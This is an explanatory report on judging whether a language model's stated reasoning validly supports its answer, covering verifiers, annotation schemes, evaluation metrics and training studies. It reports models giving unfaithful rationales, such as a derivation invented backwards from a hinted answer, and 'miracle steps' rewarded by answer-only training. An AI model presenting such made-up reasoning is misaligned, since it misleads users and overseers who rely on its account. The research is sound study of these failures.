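# Verifying Whether a Language Model's Stated Reasoning Correctly Supports Its Answer

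## What makes a rationale correct

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and people tend to read those reasons as part of the answer. A *rationale* is the text a model gives to justify its answer, whether before or after the answer itself. Researchers call a rationale a *chain of thought* when it is a sequence of steps leading to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and then adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30.

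A *verifier* is a model or procedure that takes a question, a rationale and an answer and scores or judges their correctness. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton et al., 2024) writes it as a function that returns a number between 0 and 1, with outside evidence as a further input where factual claims need checking. Verifiers are useful because a right answer does not guarantee right reasoning, especially on hard problems, where this failure is common. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that the figure for invalid reasoning with a correct answer reaches 51.8% on one set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

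An answer and its rationale can differ in correctness. Suppose someone asks at three o'clock on a Tuesday whether the corner bakery is open. The hours on the door say eight to six on Tuesdays, but the oven broke that morning and the baker announced that the shop was closed for the day and went home, so the correct answer is no.

- **Right answer, valid rationale.** "The baker announced this morning that the shop would stay shut all day. So no."
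- **Right answer, invalid rationale.** "The bakery never opens on Tuesdays. So no."
- **Wrong answer, invalid rationale.** "The bakery stays open day and night. So yes."
- **Wrong answer, valid rationale.** "The posted hours on Tuesdays are eight to six, and it is three o'clock. So yes."

The "posted hours" rationale is open to dispute. Its claims are all true, and posted hours are normally reason enough, but someone who wants the premises to guarantee the conclusion would call it incomplete because it leaves out the broken oven. In mathematics, the premises must guarantee the conclusion. A valid rationale cannot lead to a wrong answer, because true premises and truth-preserving steps never lead to a falsehood. If a derivation looks sound but its result does not match the answer key, the derivation contains a mistake, the model miscopied its own result, or the key is wrong. Outside mathematics,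 people accept good reasons that fall short of proof. For example, Jacovi and colleagues mark as correct a rationale that says more people go in and out of a Taco Bell each year because Taco Bell has thousands of locations and Roy Rogers has fewer than 500.

### The parts of correctness

A valid rationale has true factual claims and steps that together justify the answer. A rationale can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

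Each factual claim in a rationale has to be true. Lee and Hockenmaier use the narrower term *groundedness*, which means agreement with the question and any documents supplied with it. If a retrieved document gives the drummer Buddy Rich's birthplace as New York, the claim that he was born in Chicago is ungrounded. But a claim can agree with a mistaken document, so groundedness is only evidence of truth.

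Each inference has to follow from what precedes it. Suppose a rationale correctly states that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, then concludes that he died in 1965. The conclusion is false, and it also doesn't follow from the premises, since 1879 plus 76 is 1955. A reader could catch the error without looking anything up. Lee and Hockenmaier reserve the word *validity* for this property of single steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) applies the word to a whole trace, whose steps must obey the rules of the domain and agree with one another and with the conclusion. The wider sense is the one that matters when deciding whether to accept a rationale.

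A correct rationale must include everything needed to support its answer. If a solution contains the line "Next, we add 42 to 16" and no earlier line explains the 42, the reader cannot check that step, even if 42 is the right number. How much a rationale must spell out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier point to the sentence "A part of something is present in that something", which one annotation project treated as a necessary step and another did not.

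Finally, the rationale as a whole has to support the specific answer given. "The bakery opens at eight on Tuesdays" is true and on topic, but it shows only that the shop normally trades on Tuesdays, not whether it is open at three. Jacovi and colleagues give a clearer example, in which the question is whether peaches would be any good to a black widow. The rationale consists of two facts, that the black widow is a kind of spider and that a peach is a fruit, followed by the conclusion that the answer is yes. Both facts are true, but neither is a reason to answer yes.

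Support is different from what Lee and Hockenmaier call *utility*, which is how much a step helps the model reach the correct answer. Researchers often estimate utility as the probability that the model answers correctly if it continues from that step. This estimate requires only a reference answer, so it is easy to collect in bulk. But a model can write a false step and then guess the correct answer from the question itself. In that case, the false step doesn't lower the estimate, even though it does not justify the answer.

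### Labelling a rationale step by step

Jacovi and colleagues turned the definition into instructions that human annotators can follow. They split a chain of thought into sentences and treat each sentence as a step. The annotators then settle four matters for each step:

1. **Relevance.** Does the step help to answer the question? An irrelevant step does not make the chain incorrect.
2. **Step type.** An *attribution step* brings in knowledge that someone should check against an outside source. A *logical step* draws an inference from the question or from earlier steps. Some steps do both.
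3. **Attribution.** For a step with outside knowledge, the annotator reads a passage and marks the claim as fully supported, partially supported, contradicted or unsupported. *Attribution* is thus a relation between a claim and a source, and it holds only when the source supports all of the claim.
4. **Logical correctness.** A logical step is correct if a reader can infer it from the steps before it. Once a logical step fails, the label for later logical steps is undefined.

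A rationale counts as correct only if every relevant step passes. This rule is strict, but checking each step shows where and how a rationale fails, which a single verdict on the whole text cannot do.

The attribution and logic labels are designed to be independent. Annotators assume that all outside facts are true when judging logic, and that all inferences are sound when judging attribution. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model asked whether California or Texas has the bigger population. The model's answer gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The inference is correct, since 39.53 is more than 39.24, but the figure for Texas is false (the state has roughly 30 million people), so the rationale is invalid and the answer is wrong. A verifier that checks only whether each sentence follows from the last would accept this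 rationale.

Checking a claim against a paragraph requires close reading, while checking an inference requires noticing what the argument has left out. Jacovi and colleagues found that the two tasks interfere when one person does both at once, so they gave them to annotators separately. One weakness of their scheme is that it has no label for a missing premise, so annotators have to mark the gap as a logical error in the step that depended on it. A step labeled "unsupported" is also not necessarily false, since annotators saw at most three Wikipedia paragraphs per claim and the right one may not have been among them. When the team rechecked a sample of unsupported steps, about half were true.

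### Correct, faithful, plausible

A rationale can be faithful or plausible without being true, though both properties are often used as substitutes for correctness. *Faithfulness* is how far a rationale reflects the computation that produced the answer, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

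A rationale can be correct without being convincing or faithful. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks a door, a game-show host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining one. The correct argument, that switching wins two times in three, strikes many people as wrong. If a model reproduces that argument from memory without working anything out, its rationale is correct, but it doesn't convince those readers or reflect how the model reached its answer.

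A rationale can also be faithful without being correct or convincing. For example, a model might add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, and give that method as its reason for answering that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The explanation describes the computation accurately, but it is wrong, and anyone who remembers school arithmetic will find it unconvincing. Nwadike and colleagues make the general point that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

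A real example of a rationale that is only plausible comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced internal computations in Anthropic's models. As Barez and colleagues retell it, a prompt posed a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation ending in 4. The internal analysis showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The derivation looks like mathematics, but its arithmetic is spurious and its steps are a false account of how the model reached its answer.

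Mixed cases are probably more common. Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it partly relies on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. Asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the explanation leaves out the lookup. The opposite mixture appears when a model writes that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next line without comment and reaches the right perimeter. The answer is right but the rationale is invalid, and a careful reader can spot the error without access to the model's internals.

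Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful without checking whether it is true. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, describe a test in which researchers insert a random word into a question. If the word changes the model's answer and the explanation does not mention it, the explanation counts as unfaithful. A model could pass by copying the whole question into every explanation, so Siegel and colleagues instead measure whether explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistently clear association, across models and datasets, between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct. That result is only indirectly relevant here because it concerns the correctness of answers, not rationales.

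The literature uses "faithfulness" inconsistently. Lee and Hockenmaier note that many papers use it for agreement between a text and its source, which is closer to attribution. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) combines both meanings, defining a rationale as faithful if either the model's computation or the provided evidence supports it.

### Restating the answer

To support an answer, a rationale must offer something that a person could accept before accepting the answer. Suppose the question is whether dessert can be made with vegetables, and the rationale is "A dessert can be made with vegetables." This rationale is true, and the answer "yes" follows from it, but anyone who doubted the answer would doubt the rationale for the same reasons. A rationale that could support the answer is that carrot cake is a dessert and contains carrots.

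Automatic measures of rationale quality used to compare how well a model predicts the answer with and without the rationale, and credit the rationale with the improvement. A rationale that contains the answer makes prediction trivial, so it scored best. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem *label leakage* and proposes a way around it.

Their starting point is a quantity called conditional V-information. Let *X* be the question, *Y* the answer, *R* the rationale and *V* a family of prediction models. Write *H*(*Y* | *X*) for the lowest average value of −log *p*(*Y*) that any model in the family can reach when it receives only the question. The information in the rationale is then

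*I*(*R* → *Y* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *R*),

that is, the uncertainty about the answer that the rationale removes. If *R* includes a leaking part *R*<sub>L</sub>, Jiang and colleagues want the same quantity for what remains of *R* without it. Ordinary sentences mix the two so thoroughly that deletion does not work, so RORA trains the evaluating model to ignore the leak:

1. A small, weak model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. Being weak, it tends to rely on giveaway words, and an attribution method identifies which words those are.
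2. A second model rewrites only those words to suit each possible answer. "The answer is yes" also becomes "the answer is no", while most of the other text stays as it was.
3. The evaluating model trains on all the versions together, with a penalty that pushes it towards predictions that work equally well on each. Words that change from version to version while the true answer stays fixed are no use to it.

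The score is the average gain in the log-probability of the correct answer over a model that receives only the question. Jiang and colleagues tested it on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse.

| Rationale | Example | RORA | Same measure, no leakage protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts written by people | Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses. | 0.115 | 0.121 |
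| The same facts plus the answer | … The answer is True. | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| The question as a statement | Chuck Norris could ride a horse. | 0.043 | 0.505 |
| The answer alone | The answer is True. | 0.038 | 0.673 |

Without protection, the bare answer scores more than five times as high as the actual reasons. Its score of 0.673 is close to 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the gain from turning an even guess between two answers into certainty. With protection, adding the answer to good reasons barely changes the score, and the answer alone scores low.

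RORA does not measure correctness. Jiang and colleagues say that it does not address whether a rationale is factual, so an invented fact that points to the right answer could score well. Its correlation with human ratings of individual rationales was modest at 0.36, though clearly better than the 0.05 of an earlier measure. Leakage also remains a problem when researchers show a model the correct answer and have it write a matching rationale for use as training data. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) looked for phrases such as "aligns with the given label" and rewrote by hand the rationales that reasoned backwards from the label.

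### Measuring a verifier

Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 rationales, of which 50 are invalid.

| | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid rationale | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Valid rationale | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of invalid rationales that the verifier rejects, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of its rejections that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The 95 valid rationales it rejects, 10% of all valid ones, are *false alarms*. Statisticians call these false positives, but some papers on reasoning use that term for a right answer with an invalid rationale, which is nearly the opposite mistake.

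*Accuracy*, the share of all judgements that are right, is 895 in 1,000, or 89.5%. A verifier that accepts everything would catch no errors but score 95%, because when errors are rare, accuracy mostly measures agreement with the majority label. Jacovi and colleagues found the same problem with their relevance label. Since 98.6% of steps were relevant, every model they tried labelled all steps "relevant", and they report an F1 score near 0, presumably for the rare class.

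F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is high only when both are. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of the classes. In the example, F1 is 0.43 for invalid rationales and 0.94 for valid ones, so macro-F1 is 0.69. The rubber stamp gets 0 and 0.97, for a macro-F1 of 0.49, so macro-F1 correctly ranks it lower. Another formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) advises against this formula because it can give far too high a score to a classifier that is heavily biased towards one class.

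Many verifiers return a score instead of a verdict, so their counts in the table depend on the chosen rejection threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves that the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item outscores a randomly chosen negative one. For a verifier, this is the probability that a random invalid rationale is scored as more suspect than a random valid one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

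Statisticians disagree about whether AUROC suits rare errors. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) warns that it neglects precision, the share of rejected rationales that are actually invalid. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that AUROC's insensitivity to how rare errors are is an advantage, because it describes the classifier and not the dataset. Both are right about the arithmetic. If the example verifier's recall stays at 80% and its false alarm rate at 10%, its AUROC need not change as errors become rarer, but its precision falls from 89% when half the rationales are invalid to 30% when 5% are, and to about 7% when 1% are.

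## Training experiments that label rationales by their final answer

The cheapest way to train a verifier is with *answer labels*, which record only whether a solution's final answer matches the reference answer. A computer can produce them in bulk, because nobody has to read the reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set out the standard recipe using GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems:

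1. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, on the training problems. Two passes are enough, since further training makes its solutions too alike.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem. Label a solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict the label from the problem and the solution.
4. For a new problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

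Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, follow the same recipe and train their verifier with binary cross-entropy. If solution *i* has the label *y*<sub>i</sub>, and the verifier gives it the probability *p*<sub>i</sub> of being correct, the loss over *N* solutions is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − *y*<sub>i</sub>) log(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)].

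Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each solution. When the label is 1, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so training pushes the prediction towards the label.

Cobbe and colleagues report that adding a verifier trained on solutions labeled by their final answer improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. They also point out that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and still get a positive label.

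In an example from Kawabata and Sugawara, Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, was asked whether members of the US Supreme Court have longer terms than most senators. It wrote that justices serve 9-month terms and that this is longer than a senator's 6-year term, then answered yes. The answer is right because justices serve for life, so the label is 1. A verifier that gave this solution a probability of 0.1 would have judged the rationale well, but the loss would penalise it heavily.

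An answer label depends only on the question and the final answer, so a verifier that could already tell whether every answer was correct could reach zero loss without using the rationales. A rationale helps only as evidence of whether the answer is correct, when the verifier can't determine that from the question and answer alone.

Some results on GSM8K are consistent with this. With few training problems, verifiers did not help, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that they were overfitting to the correct answers. A small verifier paired with a large generator worked better than the reverse, which suggested to them that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. Performance also fell when the verifier had more than 400 solutions to choose from. A larger set is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

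Having the verifier predict the label after every token of the solution, instead of once at the end, seemed to help. This version learned more slowly but eventually performed better, possibly because it had to evaluate the reasoning along the way. The target for every prediction is still the final answer's label, not a step label, which would record whether a particular step is correct.

### How many right answers have valid rationales

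Kawabata and Sugawara measured how often a rationale that reaches the right answer is valid. They had Llama-2 7B answer StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions and asked GPT-4 to judge each rationale against the dataset's supporting facts. The answer was right in 59% of solutions, but only 19% of those had a valid rationale, or about 11% of all solutions.

The yes-or-no format explains much of this, because coin flips would get 50% right. A model that reasoned correctly on 18% of the questions and flipped a coin on the rest would score the same 59%.

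GPT-4 was instructed to judge strictly, rejecting any claim that the supplied facts did not mention and preferring "False" when in doubt, so a rationale could fail for including a true fact from elsewhere. But this strictness probably explains only a small part of the result. When the two authors read 100 of the StrategyQA rationales that GPT-4 had rejected, they found only 3 with no errors. Of the rest, 46 had only logical errors, 15 had only factual errors, 31 had both, and 5 had other faults, such as repeating the question.

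The researchers also labelled 100 rationales themselves and compared their verdicts with GPT-4's. Cohen's kappa was 0.62, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is decent agreement, but they and GPT-4 still disagreed on a fair number of rationales.

### Training on better rationales

If answer labels teach a verifier to accept bad reasoning, then better positive examples should produce a better verifier. Kawabata and Sugawara tested this with three training sets of equal size. All three used solutions with wrong answers as *negatives*, the incorrect examples that a verifier learns from. They differed in their positive examples:

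- The low-quality set took solutions with wrong answers and replaced the final answer with the right one. Almost none of this reasoning was valid.
- The baseline set used solutions with right answers, whatever their reasoning, as in the standard recipe.
- The high-quality set used only solutions with right answers whose rationales GPT-4 had accepted. GPT-4 checked up to 20 solutions per question, and the authors dropped the question if none passed.

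Each test question came with five candidate solutions. One had a right answer and a valid rationale, two had right answers but invalid rationales, and two had wrong answers and invalid rationales. *Rationale accuracy* is how often the solution the verifier scores highest has a valid rationale, and *answer accuracy* is how often that solution has the right answer. Choosing at random would give a rationale accuracy of 20% and an answer accuracy of 60%.

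A verifier that always recognised the right answer but ignored the reasoning would score 100% on answer accuracy and only 33% on rationale accuracy.

In Kawabata and Sugawara's experiments, rationale accuracy stayed near chance with the low-quality set, and reached roughly 30% with the baseline set and roughly 40% with the high-quality set. As they replaced the baseline examples with high-quality ones, a tenth at a time, rationale accuracy rose steadily but answer accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only answers would have missed the improvement.

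Part of the gain may be an artefact, because GPT-4 both chose the positive examples in the high-quality set and judged which test candidates were valid. A verifier trained on its choices could have learned to match GPT-4's judgements as well as to recognise valid reasoning.

### The REPS tournament

GPT-4's checks relied on a stronger model and on supporting facts that most datasets lack. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore proposed a method called REPS (Rationale Enhancement through Pairwise Selection), in which the generator judges its own rationales. For each training question:

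1. The generator writes many solutions, and the method keeps eight whose answers are right.
2. The eight solutions form four pairs. For each pair, the same model reads the question, the right answer and both rationales, writes a justification, and names the rationale that is better grounded in fact and more logical.
3. The model repeats each comparison five times. The order of the two rationales alternates, because models tend to favour a particular position. The majority decides the winner.
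4. The four winners meet in two matches, and the last two in a final.
5. The champion becomes a positive example for training the verifier.

That makes seven matches and 35 comparisons for every question. The experiment compared the resulting verifier with one trained on ordinary answer labels, using StrategyQA, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and DROP (questions about a passage, often requiring arithmetic). "Answers right" in the table is the score when each verifier picks from five ordinary samples.

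| Dataset | Rationale accuracy, answer labels | Rationale accuracy, REPS | Answers right, answer labels | Answers right, REPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.90% | 53.05% | 52.40% | 54.75% |
| DROP | 36.02% | 40.90% | 45.80% | 46.90% |
| StrategyQA | 30.13% | 38.96% | 67.10% | 67.25% |

When a verifier is trained on rationales labeled by their final answer, its rationale accuracy stays close to 33%, which it could reach by knowing the answers and ignoring the reasoning. REPS improves accuracy in every case, but on StrategyQA the verifier still fails to choose the valid solution about 60% of the time.

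Kawabata and Sugawara attribute the small gain on DROP to the answer label already being informative there, since flawed reasoning rarely reaches the right answer in arithmetic. This is plausible, but the baseline result doesn't fit it well. If the labels were cleaner on DROP, the ordinary verifier should have been better at finding valid rationales there, but its score of 36.02% is lower than its score on ARC-Challenge.

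The tournament format also seems to matter less on DROP. Choosing the positive examples with G-Eval, which scores each rationale separately from 1 to 5, gave 40.66% on DROP, almost the same as REPS, but only 44.99% on ARC-Challenge and 30.39% on StrategyQA.

The REPS tournament also picks a winner when every candidate rationale is bad. GPT-4 apparently found no valid rationale among 20 attempts for 285 of the 1,603 StrategyQA training questions, and on questions like these REPS can only select the least bad one. The trained verifier can also choose poorly. For a question asking whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it, the REPS verifier chose a rationale that puts the bird at 0.4 grams and the pea at 0.2 grams and concludes that they would balance. The ordinary verifier chose a rationale that uses the weight of a bee instead of a bee hummingbird.

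The authors expected better choices when they raised the number of candidates from 4 to as many as 64 and the number of comparisons per match from 3 to as many as 20, but rationale accuracy fell and the winning rationales got longer. Language models tend to prefer longer text, and a larger tournament has more rounds in which that preference can affect the result. Majority voting removes random mistakes but not a bias that every vote shares. The authors suggest tuning both settings on held-out questions, which would require some rationales with trustworthy labels.

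GPT-4's verdicts also determined which rationales counted as valid in these tests, so its mistakes carry over into the table. This is less of a concern than it was for the high-quality set, because REPS did not train on those verdicts. The authors also compared 100 pairs of selected rationales per dataset by hand, in random order, and preferred the REPS choice in 60% to 63% of them. GPT-4 preferred the REPS choice at a similar rate, 56% to 60%.

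### Why plausible explanations still accompany right answers

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *ZARA*, trained a model with about 3 billion parameters to give answers with explanations on four tasks. They then asked people whether each explanation could justify its answer. Explanations that people found plausible usually came with right answers:

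| Task | Answer right when the explanation is plausible | Answer right when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the nonsensical sentence | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| Judging whether a post is offensive | 91.8% | 56.4% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Commonsense multiple choice | 77.2% | 47.6% |

The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues measure how often a good explanation comes with a right answer, while Kawabata and Sugawara measure how often a right answer comes with a good rationale. At the StrategyQA rates, 590 of 1,000 solutions have right answers, and 112 of those 590 have good rationales. Suppose that 10 of the solutions with wrong answers also have good rationales. Then 112 of the 122 good rationales, or 92%, accompany right answers, even though 81% of the right answers have bad rationales.

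The last column of the table shows the same weakness in answer labels. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, almost nine in ten implausible explanations accompanied correct answers. Labeling by final answer would have made all of these positive examples.

The two teams also measured different things, since Chen and colleagues asked about plausibility rather than truth. A plausible explanation can support a wrong answer. In one question, Danny nearly misses a flight because he "stayed too long in an object made for humans to relax in". The expected answer is a bed, but the model chose a couch and explained that a couch is an object made for humans to relax in, which is true and a good reason for choosing it.

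Chen and colleagues used this correlation to select training data. They rewrote each explanation as a premise and each answer as a hypothesis, then had three existing models judge whether the premise supported the hypothesis. For the nonsensical sentences, the explanation had to contradict the sentence instead. They then retrained the original model on its own highest-scoring outputs, without any reference answers for them. According to *ZARA*, accuracy on the four tasks rose by 2.1 to 4.7 percentage points for the largest model, though the smallest got worse at commonsense questions. Filtering by the quality of explanations is therefore a reasonable way to collect right answers, and it works much better than using right answers to find good explanations.

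### Mathematics and newer models

We can infer little from the 19% figure about stronger models on other tasks, because Llama-2 7B is old and weak and yes-or-no questions are easy to guess. Mathematics is a harder test of the claim that models give right answers with bad reasoning, because contest answers are difficult to guess.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math families line by line, and found right answers with invalid rationales in every model and dataset they tried. In one solution, a model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 and calculated the sum as about 3.318. The true value is about 3.847, but the answer was still right because both numbers have the whole-number part 3. In another, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered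 a contest problem under seven headings such as "Simplify the formula" and gave the correct number without ever writing down a formula.

Right answers had invalid rationales more often on harder problems, and more often in general-purpose models than in models trained for mathematics. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate of invalid rationales than the Llama model with 70 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped steps and made logical errors more often. Sampling more solutions and picking the best with a trained verifier produced more right answers, but people still accepted fewer solutions than had right answers.

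In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted such failures by type, using solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with answer labels alone.

| Failure | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
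| Overgeneralisation | Tests *n* = 1, 2, 3 and concludes that the rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused working, writes *x* = 1003 with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Errors that do not affect the outcome | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|*x*\| | 15 |

The two teams' counts are not comparable because Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer, while Mang and colleagues gave such errors their own category. Both standards are defensible, but under this report's definition, a rationale with a false step is invalid even if the error cancels out.

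*Miracle steps* are a category of invalid rationale in which the right result appears without anything that leads to it. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling the answer. To test this, they made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% of the problems with other kinds of invalid rationale. Lucky guessing is unlikely, because many of the answers were three-digit numbers or algebraic expressions. Memorised answers from the training data would explain the pattern, but Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation.

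They also tested four leading 2025 models on 32 problems that the small Qwen model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with valid reasoning. Invalid rationales made up 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These models clearly still produced invalid rationales, but the results don't show how often they do so in general, because the researchers chose problems that invite bad reasoning. The rates are also imprecise, since each model had fewer than 30 solutions.

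### Answer labels as rewards

Researchers now use answer labels to train the models that write rationales, as well as the verifiers that judge them. In reinforcement learning with an *outcome reward*, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts with right answers more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through a miracle step, an unjustified jump, gets the same reward as a valid proof.

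Mang and colleagues replaced this reward with one based on rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the failures in their table, and scored sample solutions from 0 to 10. They then trained a small Qwen model to predict those scores from the problem, the rubric and the solution, and used its predictions as the reward.

Of the correct answers with a rubric score of 0, 98.2% had invalid rationales, as did 17.6% of those with a score of 10. The rubric model detected invalid rationales with an F1 of 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a model given only a description of the failure types and 0.381 for an existing process reward model, which scores individual steps.

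Training with the rubric reward instead of the outcome reward raised the share of problems solved from a 2024 US mathematics contest from 26.7% to 62.6%. The model had 1,024 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. Across the evaluation, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer derivations allow more mistakes.

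Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and judged the final results, so the model may partly have learned to produce output that Gemini rates highly. Human checks reduce this concern, since Gemini's verdicts agreed well with those of experts (F1 of 0.90) and the checks found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. It is unclear whether the rubrics themselves helped or whether any feedback from such a strong model would have helped as much. The team did not run that comparison because of its cost.

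Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied the effects of outcome rewards outside contest mathematics. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured the *sufficiency* of its reasoning before and after training. To do this, they deleted the final answer from each rationale and gave the rest to a second model, once with the original question and once without it. A rationale counts as sufficient if the second model reaches the same answer both times.

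Outcome rewards improved accuracy, but sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a task about transforming grids of numbers, for example, the model came to write vague plans in place of the intermediate grids. Sufficiency rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. On many of the other tasks, the model may not have needed the reasoning at all. Where sufficiency ended up low, and the rationale also had little influence on the model's answer, a version trained to answer directly did about as well. (That influence is a matter of faithfulness, which the team measured separately.)

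Like RORA, this test does not check whether a rationale is true. It is more useful for detecting failure, because if a capable reader cannot tell from a rationale what the answer should be, the rationale does not adequately support that answer.

Yu and colleagues found two fairly cheap remedies. On eight tasks where sufficiency had collapsed to below 0.1, they first trained the model on a few worked rationales from a stronger model and then applied the outcome reward as before. Two to eight examples were enough to bring sufficiency to about 0.5, and 512 examples brought it to about 0.75. The other remedy adds sufficiency to the reward:

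reward = outcome reward + *α* × sufficiency.

With *α* = 1, sufficiency improved and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its rationale, but sufficiency also improved on a stricter test that removes any paraphrase of the question. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

### Verifying by working backwards from the answer

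A verifier can also use answer labels without learning to predict them. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trains a second language model to take a question and an answer and generate the chain of thought that the first model would have written to reach that answer.

Simply imitating successful chains was not enough, because the inverse model learned to ignore the answer. Korman therefore added a contrastive term. For a given question, let *ℓ*<sub>+</sub> be the average log-probability per token that the inverse model gives to chains with right answers, and *ℓ*<sub>−</sub> the same for chains with wrong answers. The extra loss is

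max(*m* − (*ℓ*<sub>+</sub> − *ℓ*<sub>−</sub>), 0),

which is zero only when the first average exceeds the second by at least the margin *m*. To verify a new solution, the inverse model calculates how probable the written chain is, given the question and the proposed answer. A higher probability counts as evidence that the answer is right, and no reference answer is needed at this stage.

Korman tested this by having the inverse model choose among 32 solutions from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, on questions where the 32 included both right and wrong solutions. In Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines four given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, the inverse model chose a right answer 96.9% of the time. Choosing the most common answer worked 75.3% of the time, and choosing the solution with the shortest chain worked 86.9% of the time. On GSM8K, the inverse model scored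 76.5% and the most common answer scored 75.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

On GSM8K, the inverse model did better than choosing the most common answer only when most of the 32 solutions were wrong, which average accuracy doesn't show. In those cases, it found a right solution 38.3% of the time, against 19.3% for the most common answer. When most solutions were right, it found one 92.7% of the time, against 99.7%.

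Countdown is an unusually favourable case for labelling rationales by their final answer. Its answer is a complete expression that contains most of the solution, and anyone with a calculator can check it without a verifier. A GSM8K answer is a single number, which shows much less about how to reach it.

Korman tested only whether the selected answers were right, so it is unknown whether the selected rationales were valid. The training data give some reason to doubt that they were, because chains with right answers count as good examples whatever their reasoning. If a certain kind of bad argument often leads this generator to right answers, the inverse model will learn to assign arguments of that kind a high probability.

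## Training experiments that label each step or have the verifier write a critique

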